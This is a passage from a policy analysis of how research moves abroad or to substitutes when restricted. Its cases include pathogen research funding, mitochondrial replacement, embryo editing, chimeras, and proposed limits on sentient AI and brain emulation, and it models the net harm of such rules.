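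As with IVF research in the 1980s, the government also loses information when it withdraws grants. NIH supervised its Wuhan partners badly, but it could at least demand progress reports, and the inspector general could later examine how EcoHealth had spent the money. If another funder takes over a project abroad, American officials may never hear about its accidents.

### The argument that safer laboratories will lose work

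The critics' strongest argument about displacement is that American laboratories will stop while scientists elsewhere continue with weaker precautions, but few have made it in exactly that form. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology comes closest in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He would rather the government invest in facilities and training so that laboratories can do the research safely, though he also sees the policy as a step towards getting other countries to meet American standards. Other critics worry more about losing research that could help in the next pandemic. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, says that ending the funding undermines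 the country's main defence.

Suppose the United States stops 11 projects, the number that never received an exemption from the 2014 pause, and that a foreign laboratory is five times as likely as an American one to let a virus escape. If two of the projects move there, they carry as much risk as ten did in the United States, so the total risk falls slightly. If three move, they carry as much risk as 15, and the policy makes an accident more likely. With so few projects and such uneven risks, the decisions of one or two teams could determine whether the policy reduces the risk.

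The figure of five is invented, and the true ratio would depend on where the work went. A well-run laboratory in Europe or Japan might be no riskier than an American one, and the accidents of 2014 happened at leading American institutions. Part of the risk also doesn't depend on the laboratory. Michael Osterholm, a former member of NSABB, worried most about published results that could help someone make a weapon, which are equally dangerous wherever the experiment took place.

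If countries that already fund this research continue as before, the American ban removes some risk without adding any. NSABB's working group thought that American decisions could influence policy worldwide, so other governments might adopt restrictions of their own, which would make the displacement share negative.

The government replies that some experiments should not take place anywhere, so the policy encourages every country to end them, whoever pays. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), says that the limits on foreign work strengthen global safeguards. Those limits answer the complaint that American agencies could fund work abroad that they would not allow at home. They do less to address the worry about laboratories that never needed American money, because the policy only encourages countries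 to end the experiments there.

Some people who favour stricter control also have doubts. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said officials could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. If it does have that effect, scientists may abandon safe projects that fall near the boundary, and the policy will stop far more work than its definitions cover.

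### Since July 2026

Agencies had 90 days to set up the independent board and 120 days to publish detailed guidance, which put the start of the new system in mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the projects NIH had already paused would stay paused until the board and guidance were in place. NIH does not appear to have published the guidance by early December, so it is too early to know which projects will end permanently or whether any have moved.

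The agency has also restricted some related research. According to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), in October it revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife, a ban that researchers consider at odds with the network's purpose. Other countries can still fund such searches, and the viruses are often found there.

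In August, NIH (2026) also proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines, which date from 1976, with a biosafety policy that covers all biological hazards. The consultation closed on 19 October. Better general safety rules would reduce the risk from research that continues in the United States and widen the safety gap between American laboratories and any less careful ones that took over their work.

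## Embryo editing, mitochondrial replacement and chimeras taken abroad, 2015 to 2026

A New York fertility doctor took a restricted procedure to another country, and several companies have considered doing the same. By contrast, nobody has shown that an American team moved dangerous pathogen research overseas because of a funding pause. A fertility clinic is far easier to set up than a high-containment laboratory, and its staff can ship frozen embryos abroad.

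### From New York to Guadalajara

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, have a few genes of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. About one child in 5,000 is born with mutations in these genes that can cause devastating disease, according to Newcastle Hospitals, which runs Britain's treatment programme. In mitochondrial replacement, an embryologist removes the nucleus from a donor's egg and puts the mother's in its place. The child has the parents' nuclear genes and the donor's mitochondria, which a girl would pass on to her own children.

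In 2015 a Jordanian couple sought help from John Zhang, who ran the New Hope Fertility Center in New York. Two of their children had died of Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease, one at eight months and the other at six years. Zhang's team modified five eggs, and one of the resulting embryos developed with a normal set of chromosomes. A boy was born on 6 April 2016.

Early reports placed the whole procedure in Mexico. The team later revealed that it had done the egg work in New York and shipped a frozen embryo to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara for transfer to the mother's womb. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano had to publish a correction to *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (2017) because they had analysed the case as if everything had happened in Mexico.

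The American rule people usually connect with this case is the Aderholt amendment, a rider of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending laws every year since December 2015. It stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any clinical trial in which scientists create or modify a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. Because such trials need the FDA's permission, the rider effectively bans them.

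But the rider cannot be why Zhang went to Mexico, because Congress passed it in December 2015 and BuzzFeed dates the procedure there to that summer, which fits a birth in April 2016. An older restriction is a better explanation. In 2001 the FDA told fertility clinics that they needed its permission for experiments of this kind. According to a letter from the FDA (2017), Zhang first asked for a meeting about a trial on 22 April 2016, 16 days after the birth.

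One member of the team said they had gone to Mexico because it had "no rules". Fortune (2016) reported that Zhang defended the procedure by saying that saving lives was the ethical thing to do. Scientific American's *"3-Parent Baby" Claim Raises Hopes--and Ethical Concerns* describes an earlier experiment abroad, in China in 2003, in which his team transferred three embryos to a woman who then miscarried.

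The team therefore moved work abroad to avoid an approval requirement, but it moved only the last step. It made the embryo in New York, and that procedure created much of the risk to the child.

Oversight was thin in both countries. The clinic's ethics committee in Mexico approved the method and a plan to follow the child's health until age 18, but no committee approved the work in New York, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*. Mexico had federal regulations on fertility research, and Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano originally argued that the team had broken them. The boy was healthy at seven months. His parents have since declined further tests of his mitochondria unless he would benefit from them, so other families can learn little from his case.

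The FDA replied to Zhang in August 2017 that nobody could legally carry out this research on people in the United States, and that exporting the embryo was illegal unless an exemption applied, according to The Niche's *FDA chides US doc who genetically modified human embryo*. It also objected to his marketing. BioEdge's *New York doctor told to stop marketing 3-person IVF technique* reports that the clinic had advertised the procedure as a way to reverse the effects of age on eggs, and had offered to take women to Mexico for about $80,000. The agency sent an "untitled" letter, which is milder than a formal warning. Leigh Turner, a bioethicist quoted by Gizmodo, said Zhang's company could continue only by moving to another country.

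### Licensed treatment in Britain and sales elsewhere

Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015. Its fertility regulator, the HFEA, granted the only licence to a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. The HFEA decides each patient's case separately and says only people at very high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease are eligible. By 2023 it had approved 32 patients, BioNews reported.

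The Newcastle team published its results in 2025. Eight of 22 patients had become pregnant, and eight children had been born. Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* reports that all eight were healthy at birth and developing normally. Three later had health problems that did not appear to come from the procedure, and doctors treated them successfully. Families waited a decade after the law changed for these results, but doctors can now tell new patients far more than they could from Zhang's single case.

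Some clinics elsewhere sell the procedure for a different purpose. In 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable gene editing, publicised investigations by *Nature* and the health news site STAT. *Nature* found a small number of clinics offering donated mitochondria to improve the chances of having a baby. STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer the technique to foreign patients.

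The evidence that mitochondrial replacement treats infertility is very weak. In a 2023 study, 6 of 25 women had babies, and in a 2019 study, 1 of 30 did. ScienceNet.cn's Chinese-language article *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (2026), which summarises a *Nature* investigation, reports that neither study had a control group. A clinic in Kyiv nevertheless sells treatment packages from $7,400. Some mice with two types of mitochondria look healthy at birth but develop heart and muscle problems as adults, so doctors worry that nobody is monitoring children who may already have been born through the procedure.

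Part of this trade is probably displaced. An American woman who pays a clinic abroad because the rider keeps her from joining a trial at home gets the same procedure with less follow-up, so r could well be above 1. But a Ukrainian woman treated in Kyiv was not displaced by an American rule, and no one appears to have counted the clinics' patients by country of origin. The rider also prevents the clinical research that would show whether the treatment is safe and effective, as Turner pointed out, and s and r don't include this harm.

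### Human cells in monkey embryos

A chimera is an animal with cells from more than one individual or species. Scientists add human stem cells to animal embryos to study development, and hope eventually to grow human organs in pigs for transplant. The main ethical worry is that the human cells might contribute to an animal's brain, eggs or sperm.

In September 2015 NIH stopped funding research that puts human pluripotent cells into the embryos of other vertebrates before gastrulation, the stage at which the main layers of the body form. Hyun (2016) wrote in *What's Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera Research?* that NIH was about to lift the halt, but a 2021 paper, *Running the full human developmental clock in interspecies chimeras*, still listed the halt among the obstacles to the field. The halt affected only federal money. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* notes that federal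 law does not restrict the creation of these animals.

Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, then at the Salk Institute in California, worked around the halt with private funding and in 2017 reported pig embryos containing human cells. His group did its monkey work in Kunming, China, with Weizhi Ji and Tao Tan. The team put 25 human cells into each of 132 macaque embryos and grew the embryos in dishes, without transferring any to a womb. Ten days later 103 were still developing, and by the 19th day after fertilisation three were alive. The team published the results in *Cell* in April 2021.

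The Spanish newspaper *El País* had reported in July 2019 that the group was working in China to avoid legal obstacles. Spain, where some of the collaborators worked, may have had such obstacles, but an American laboratory using private money faced no federal ban. The 2015 halt made little difference to this experiment, because NIH's 2009 guidelines already barred funding for putting human pluripotent cells into early primate embryos.

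Access to monkeys and to expertise in growing their embryos probably mattered more. Kunming had a large research colony, part of the national programme described earlier, and in 2019 Ji and Tan's group had shown how to keep monkey embryos alive in a dish for up to 20 days, a method the human-monkey experiment depended on. The law may have ruled out Spain, but Izpisua Belmonte would have had good reasons to go to Kunming anyway. If he would have gone without the restriction, the experiment does not count as displaced.

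It is also unclear whether moving the experiment made it more harmful. A Chinese institution reviewed it, and the experiment would have raised the same questions about mixing human and monkey cells if it had been done in California.

### He Jiankui's experiment

On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first children from edited embryos, twin girls he called Lulu and Nana. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* describes specialists' objection that doctors already had simpler ways to prevent a father from infecting his child.

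The evidence suggests that He Jiankui's work did not move to China from the West, though people sometimes cite it as an example of that. He was a Chinese scientist who had studied in the United States and returned to China in 2012, before anyone had used CRISPR in human cells and before Congress passed the rider. He recruited Chinese couples and worked with Chinese embryologists.

He Jiankui's experiment was not allowed in China either. Guidelines from 2003 prohibited starting a pregnancy with edited embryos, and Chinese investigators found that he had forged the ethics approval. A Shenzhen court concluded that he and two colleagues had knowingly broken Chinese regulations, according to *Human genome editing*. Because he was not escaping a foreign restriction, his work does not count toward the share of research displaced by any other country's rules.

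Several scientists abroad knew something of He Jiankui's plans. Michael Deem of Rice University in Texas, his former doctoral adviser, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when participants gave their consent, though Deem's lawyers later denied that he had done research on people. He Jiankui had also talked to three researchers at Stanford University: Stephen Quake, Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut. Stanford investigated and found in 2019 that they had not taken part in his research. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and objected, but did not make it public.

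*Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* still describes the support He Jiankui received from his scientific contacts as unclear. Even if a foreign colleague helped him, that would count as displacement only if a rule at home had led the colleague to work in China instead, and no such case has come to light.

In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that one of his two colleagues was sentenced to two years and the other to 18 months, suspended. They were charged with practising medicine without a licence, because Chinese criminal law had no specific offence for what they had done.

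China then closed the gap in its law. Article 1009 of its new Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow national rules and not to endanger health or offend ethics. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes this as the first such provision in Chinese law. A criminal law amendment, in force since 1 March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. An American company looking for a permissive country in 2026 would therefore find China stricter than in 2018.

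### American embryo-editing companies

Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, three American start-ups interested in editing embryos for pregnancy, came to public attention in 2025. Each has responded differently to the US ban.

Cathy Tie co-founded the first, originally called Manhattan Project, and told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work openly. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then launched Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States and said it focused solely on research. It also intends to offer mitochondrial replacement if American law changes. In September the company was testing its gene-repair technology on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*).

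Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025), in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned*, reported that the San Francisco company Preventive had been searching abroad for places that allow embryo editing, and that its executives had privately said a couple with a genetic disease was interested in taking part. Preventive's investors include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Long told KQED that one possible location was the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. Preventive's co-founder Lucas Harrington maintains that its research is still preclinical, meaning it has not reached patients.

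Reports differ on what Bootstrap Bio planned to do in Honduras. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report, based on information from investors, that the company might begin trials with edited embryos there in 2026 or 2027. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that when co-founder Chase Denecke talked on a podcast about Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras, he was discussing gene-editing trials in adults. The company may have had both plans, but the evidence for the embryo trials is second-hand.

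None of the three appears to have announced a pregnancy or a confirmed foreign site by early December 2026, so relocation is still only a threat. The timetable is also disputed. Max Berry, who co-founded another company, Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. A month earlier, three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy had estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would alone take much more than a decade.

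The main technical problem is mosaicism, in which CRISPR edits some of an embryo's cells and not others. An embryologist can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look fine when the rest do not. Any error could also pass to later generations. A country without an experienced regulator would be a bad place to discover such errors, so r could be well above 1 if a company went ahead early. But even if Congress dropped the rider, the FDA might refuse or delay a trial on safety grounds, in which case the agency's ordinary rules would cause much of the displacement.

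The rider does not forbid Americans to work in a country where editing is legal, but patent licences may restrict that work. The Broad Institute, which licenses several leading CRISPR methods, told Undark that its licences prohibit any use for heritable changes in humans. A licensed company that breaks this condition abroad risks losing access to the technology, much as a university scientist risks losing a federal grant.

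Few couples need embryo editing to have a healthy child, because most can have their embryos screened instead. Fewer than a dozen American births a year might benefit, according to an analysis of 19 genetic diseases cited by Undark. If companies went abroad only to serve these couples, very few procedures would move. Berry thinks the real demand is for enhancement, such as taller or more intelligent children. Companies abroad could try to meet that demand too, and many more procedures might then move, although scientists doubt that editing could do much for traits that depend on so many genes.

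### From a few cases to a rate

Zhang's case shows that one motivated doctor is enough to move restricted work abroad. It doesn't show how common relocation is, because the displacement share, s, also depends on how many teams gave up or never tried. If American rules deterred ten clinics from offering mitochondrial replacement in the United States in 2015 and only Zhang's went abroad, s would be 0.1. If they deterred only two, s would be 0.5. Clinics rarely announce that they have dropped an idea, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

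The number of moves is also uncertain. Zhang publicized his case because he wanted credit for being first, and outsiders were still wrong for months about where he had made the embryo. A clinic that repeats someone else's procedure has no such reason to publish. Journalists found the trade in mitochondrial replacement for infertility by investigating clinics, and they may have missed some. Famous failures also lead people to overcount, since those who remember He Jiankui as an example of research escaping to China are counting a move that never happened.

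### Ethics dumping and the TRUST code

The European Commission coined the term "ethics dumping" for a funding call in 2013, according to the European Research Council's *Equitable research is not rocket science*. The term means exporting unethical research practices from richer countries to poorer ones. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, researchers may do this deliberately, to avoid the rules at home, or by accident, because they don't understand local conditions.

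The Commission then funded the TRUST project, which ran from 2015 to 2018 and wrote a code of conduct for research partnerships between rich and poor settings. The team drew on advice from groups that researchers had often exploited, including the San people of southern Africa and sex workers in Nairobi. The TRUST (2018) code has 23 short articles based on fairness, respect, care and honesty. Under the code, researchers should plan studies with local people, report the results back to them, and get approval from an ethics committee in the host country even if one at home has already agreed.

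Under one article of the code, researchers should not carry out a study in a poorer country if a richer one would prohibit or severely restrict it. The code allows exceptions for local conditions, such as a disease that richer countries do not have, but researchers must justify any exception publicly. Under the code, researchers should also follow the stricter of the two countries' animal welfare standards.

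The Commission adopted the code in 2018, and applicants to its main research programme have to follow it, according to Schroeder, who coordinated the project. Like an American grant condition, the code therefore applies wherever the funded research takes place. The University of Cape Town adopted it in 2019. But Pamela Andanda, who helped develop the code, finds that ethics dumping keeps appearing in new forms. In *Why values*, she argues that more rules will not stop it unless researchers share the values behind them.

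The term "ethics dumping" fits only some of the cases above. Zhang took a procedure he could not legally offer at home to a poorer country, but his patients were Jordanian and he did the riskiest step in New York. The human-monkey experiment was closer to an equal partnership, because it relied on Chinese scientists with skills their foreign partners lacked. A company that edited embryos in the United Arab Emirates could avoid American rules, but this would not be ethics dumping in the Commission's sense, because the country is rich. The code would bind such a company, or a clinic like Zhang's, only if it wanted money from a funder that had adopted the code.

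## Proposed limits on sentient AI and brain emulation, 2021 to 2026

Nobody can yet test whether a computer system is sentient, whereas an inspector can count rats or the days an embryo has spent in a dish. Rules on sentient AI therefore have to restrict something else, such as a researcher's aim, a method or a feature of the system that engineers can check. Work may then move to whatever the rules don't cover.

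### What the proposals cover

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the broadest proposal. In *Artificial suffering* (2021), he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. He expected people to refine it as they learned more, so it could end early, continue past 2050 or give way to narrower limits on particular kinds of experience.

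The words "knowingly risks" could be read narrowly to cover a few laboratories that study machine consciousness, or broadly to cover every leading AI company. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) cites an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that the chance of some AI system being conscious by 2030 is well above 0.1 percent, and that even much smaller risks are too large to ignore. A company that accepts this argument and continues anyway is arguably taking the risk knowingly. But a rule that depends on what a company knows also gives the company a reason to avoid investigating the risk.

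Patrick Butlin, a philosopher, and Theodoros Lappas, who is affiliated with the London company Conscium, oppose the moratorium in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. They argue that companies might create conscious systems by accident anyway, and cite Perceiver, an AI design that unintentionally included parts of a "global workspace", a mechanism for sharing information across a system that one theory treats as the basis of consciousness. They propose voluntary principles instead. An organisation that adopted them would:

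- give priority to research that helps to understand AI consciousness, test for it and prevent mistreatment;
- build conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to that research, and with measures to minimise suffering;
- proceed in stages and consult outside experts on whether to continue;
- share what it learns, except information that could help irresponsible developers build conscious systems;
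- avoid overconfident or misleading claims about AI consciousness.

Under Butlin and Lappas's principles, an organisation that finds it has accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause and not release it. The principles also allow organisations to withhold dangerous information, which might limit displacement because a less careful laboratory could not simply copy the work. The principles carry no penalties, although Butlin and Lappas suggest that investors and other funders could require organisations to follow them.

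Some writers in the effective altruism movement have proposed more selective bans. One would deny funding to projects that openly aim to build conscious AI, and perhaps to work on giving AI systems a model of themselves or good and bad feelings. Another would allow sentient AI but ban creating AI that suffers. Developers would find the second harder to follow, since it requires knowing how a system feels as well as whether it feels anything.

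None of these proposals singles out brain emulation, but a rule based on aims or methods would be easiest to apply to it. A team trying to copy a conscious brain can hardly deny that the copy might be conscious, whereas a company training a chatbot can. A broad rule could therefore end up restricting little besides emulation.

### The law in December 2026

No country appears to restrict research on the grounds that it might create sentient AI. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, knew of no government or international body with a plan for this possibility, and noted that the EU's AI Act does not mention it. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 as the most concrete legal precedent. The Act set up a committee to examine how government policy affects sentient animals, but the committee cannot ban or license experiments.

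Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them legal personhood or include related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. A rule on sentient AI would be hard to reconcile with a legal code that says no AI system is sentient.

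*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) says these bills might discourage research even though they do not restrict its funding. It compares them with a 1996 law that stopped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its money to promote gun control. That law did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for such research fell by 96 percent.

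PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* reports that another Tennessee bill would make it a crime to knowingly train an AI to act as a companion or as "a sentient human". A developer could comply by training the system to deny that it has feelings. This would not remove any feelings the system had, but researchers would lose one possible sign of them.

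Existing rules on experiments may favour simulation. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which Jung and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. They remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike experiments on living people, have no limits. There is no reason to think their simulation could suffer. But if such models become much more detailed, the rules protecting patients and animals will give scientists a reason to experiment on unprotected simulations instead.

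### The state of brain emulation

Nobody has convincingly emulated even a fly's brain. Scientists have mapped all the connections in one, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. But in 2025 no method could record every signal from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a model of more than 125,000 fly neurons controlling a virtual body, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, responded that the field needs careful definitions and agreed tests of success. In September, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), the Janelia research campus and Google released a map of a male fly's nervous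 system with more than 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists were soon using it to play video games. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength and timing, and that the simulated fly in one popular demonstration had largely learned a single music track. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That schedule looks optimistic, though AI tools have already made the mapping much faster.

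### Four ways around a rule on emulation

Suppose a government banned brain emulation, or stopped paying for it, and left trained AI alone.

Method substitution would mean pursuing the same goal with machine learning. This could work for a developer who wants a system with human abilities, but not for a scientist who wants to know how a particular brain produces them.

Researchers could move only part of their work abroad, as John Zhang did when he made an embryo in New York and shipped it to Mexico. A team could scan a brain in a country that bans emulation and send the data to one that does not. Scanning a brain and mapping its connections are standard neuroscience, so a ban would probably have to allow both.

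A company like Eon could easily replace public funding with private money because it is already a private start-up. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that start-ups and specially created research organisations may suit large emulation projects better than university laboratories do. If the field moves towards private money after a funding ban, some of that shift would have happened anyway.

Reclassification may be the hardest kind of evasion to prevent. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to match a brain's inner workings only at a chosen level of detail, so a team could leave out some of the biology and call the result a simulation rather than an emulation.

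The line between emulation and trained AI is also blurring without any regulatory pressure. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The model would learn from data, as a chatbot does, but the data would come from brains and the purpose would be to imitate one. A law that restricted only emulation would need to specify whether it covered such a model.

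When researchers relocate or find other funding, the experiment changes little, so the harm ratio r would be about 1 unless the new laboratory treated its emulations worse. The ratio is much less certain when researchers switch to trained AI.

### The case that risk would move to trained AI

A rule against emulating humans might lead developers to use trained AI instead, since it already offers many of the abilities they might want from an emulation. If trained systems are harder to assess for sentience and run in far greater numbers, the rule could increase the suffering it was meant to prevent.

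Holly Elmore, a biologist who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, explains why sentience in AI is hard to assess in *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*. Scientists who study pain in another mammal can reason from its similar brain and shared evolutionary history, but a language model has neither. If it has feelings, a right answer might feel good to it, or its feelings might have no connection with its words. Elmore would have more confidence in a well-made brain emulation, but worries that one with a slight fault might suffer without showing it. Elmore concludes that developers should pause AI in general, rather than restrict only emulation.

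Caviola and Saad asked 67 people with relevant expertise about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave an 88 percent chance that some brain simulation could in principle have experiences, and a 70 percent chance that some machine-learning system could. For which would come first, however, the median estimates were 50 percent for machine learning and 15 percent for a brain simulation. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, which matters more for the absolute figures than for the contrast between the two types. If the respondents are right, a rule limited to emulation would not cover the more likely source of the first sentient AI, even if the rule moved no research elsewhere.

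These percentages concern whole categories, not particular systems, so they do not give the harm ratio. If they did apply to single systems, a trained system would carry about 0.8 times the risk of an emulation (70/88). The number of copies could matter far more. If a project that would have run one emulation instead ran 1,000 copies of a trained system, and each copy could suffer as much as the emulation, r would be about 800. But people can copy emulations too, so the gap in numbers might not last once emulations had commercial uses.

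Some survey respondents thought a moratorium on all digital minds could push research underground, or push developers towards less human-like systems whose goals are harder to align with ours. Others feared that if a moratorium delayed the first digital minds until after years of progress in computing, developers could create very large numbers of them before anyone had written rules for their treatment. But only 8 of the 65 people who answered the question thought a moratorium until 2040 would be bad.

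A pause on more advanced AI could also shift work to weaker trained systems. In a reply to Elmore, one reader suggested that people might use many more copies of them to do the work of one stronger system. If the weaker systems can suffer, total suffering could rise, as it can when a laboratory replaces a few monkeys with hundreds of mice.

### Why the shift might be small

AI companies would train new systems for their customers whether or not anyone restricted emulation. The only systems that count as displaced work are therefore any extra ones built because a restriction led emulation researchers or their funders to switch to machine learning.

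Few people could switch. Even counting those in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, Zanichelli and colleagues put the total at no more than about 5,000 worldwide. The extra harm should be compared with the harm that the restricted emulation work would have caused, as in the product s × r. The extra harm would probably be tiny compared with any harm the AI industry already causes to its systems, but the harm from the emulation work might be tiny too.

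Suppose the emulation work would have caused 1 unit of expected harm and trained AI causes 10,000. If the people and money that switch increase the harm from trained AI by a hundredth of 1 percent, they add 1 unit and cancel the whole benefit of the rule. If they increase it by a thousandth of 1 percent, the rule keeps 90 percent of its benefit, but no one could measure the difference between these two cases.

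Emulation researchers also have different aims from AI companies. Many want to understand how neural circuits produce perception and memory, and clinicians hope for a quick way to test treatments, but a chatbot is a poor substitute for either purpose. Those who hope that a brain-like AI would share human values are more likely to switch to other AI research, since others there are working on the same problem. Some of the rest might take machine learning jobs unrelated to their original aims if their projects closed and their skills were in demand.

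Supporters of a narrow ban on deliberately conscious AI add that it is unlikely to start a race, because the benefits of machine consciousness are unclear and a country that gave it up would have little to lose. Butlin and Lappas point out, however, that some researchers think consciousness would make AI more capable or safer, and that laboratories or countries might compete for the prestige of being first. The argument is also weaker for emulation, which could help science and medicine whether or not the emulated brain is conscious.

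At present, a limit on brain emulation would probably move little work into trained AI, and it would prevent little suffering because existing emulations are crude models of small nervous systems. If emulation ever became a practical way to produce digital workers, many more people would want it for purposes that trained AI could also serve, so a ban would move more work into trained AI.

### How well the precedents fit

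When Japan and the United States restricted work with human embryonic stem cells, nobody had a way to make similar cells without an embryo. Emulation researchers could switch to trained AI immediately, because it already exists and is far ahead of emulation for most practical purposes. But most people who would accept trained AI as a substitute have already chosen it without any rule. Those who still work on emulation tend to want something that machine learning does not offer, which keeps s low for now.

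The stem cell substitute also removed the original moral objection, whereas a rat that suffers in a test for the EU's chemicals law is no better off than one in a cosmetics test. Trained AI could resemble either case. If trained systems cannot feel anything, r is zero and the switch from emulation is benign. They might also become more troubling over time, as embryo models did when scientists made them more complete, because AI developers may add features that theories link to consciousness, intentionally or not. A rule that covered only emulation would resemble the American law that protects monkeys but not laboratory mice, because it would cover the systems whose sentience people find easiest to accept and leave out the much more numerous trained systems.

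Emulation work is hard to move before the brain has been scanned but can be very easy to move afterwards. Scanning requires animals, expensive microscopes and skilled staff, which ties it to certain places, much as Western scientists could continue monkey research only where there were colonies. The resulting map is a file, so hobbyists anywhere could use the map of the male fly once researchers had released it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. For now, mammal emulation remains hard to move even after scanning, because images of even a small mammal's brain can take up around a billion gigabytes, and simulating it needs more memory and faster connections between chips than most people can afford. A rule on mouse emulation could therefore focus on a few large projects, whereas a rule on fly emulation would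 have to stop the release of data to have much effect.

Breaches would be harder to detect than in most of the earlier cases. A fertility clinic has patients, and a cosmetics company must keep a file on every product, but a private simulation may leave no trace outside the computer that runs it. Emulation teams have so far wanted attention, as Eon's announcement suggests, but a ban would give them a reason to keep quiet. A developer who suspected that a system was suffering would also be less willing to ask for help, since doing so might mean admitting to a crime. Even an inspector with full access could check only how the developer had made the system, because, as Metzinger acknowledges, no theory can clearly determine whether it is conscious.

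The EU's cosmetics rules covered sales as well as experiments, so companies had little to gain by moving tests abroad. Brain emulation has almost no products yet, and a sales ban would matter little to a scientist who wants to publish a paper, but more to an investor who hopes to sell the labour of emulated workers. AI companies already depend on sales, so a sales ban would influence trained AI much more than emulation.

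These comparisons suggest a low displacement share in the near future, mostly because emulation researchers have their own aims. They provide very little evidence about the harm ratio, because none of the earlier substitutes raised this much doubt about whether it could suffer.

### What different shares and ratios imply

The formula from the start shows how much the uncertainty about r matters. The net change in harm, as a proportion of the harm the rule removes, is s × r − 1.

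| Displacement share (s) | r = 0.5 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −95% | −80% | no change |
| 0.4 | −80% | −20% | +300% |
| 1 | −50% | +100% | +900% |

If 40 percent of the restricted work reappears and each unit does twice as much harm as before, total harm falls by 20 percent. If the same share reappears but each unit does ten times as much harm, total harm rises to four times its original level.

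These inputs are illustrative. No precedent supplies them, and a share taken from stem cells or cosmetics should not be treated as a forecast for AI. The table shows what people would have to believe to support or oppose the rule. Someone who thinks a tenth of emulation work would move to trained AI should still support the rule on these grounds unless the displaced work is at least ten times as harmful. Someone who expects all of it to move should oppose the rule on the same grounds if the displaced work is even slightly more harmful.

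Someone who is fairly confident that the rule would help can still have reason to oppose it, because a small chance of a very bad outcome can outweigh the likely benefit. Suppose s is 0.4 and there is a 90 percent chance that r is 0.5 and a 10 percent chance that it is 10. The average r is 1.45, so expected harm falls by 42 percent. If the unlikely value of r is instead 100, because developers run huge numbers of copies, the average is 10.45 and expected harm more than quadruples.

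### What each kind of rule would leave open

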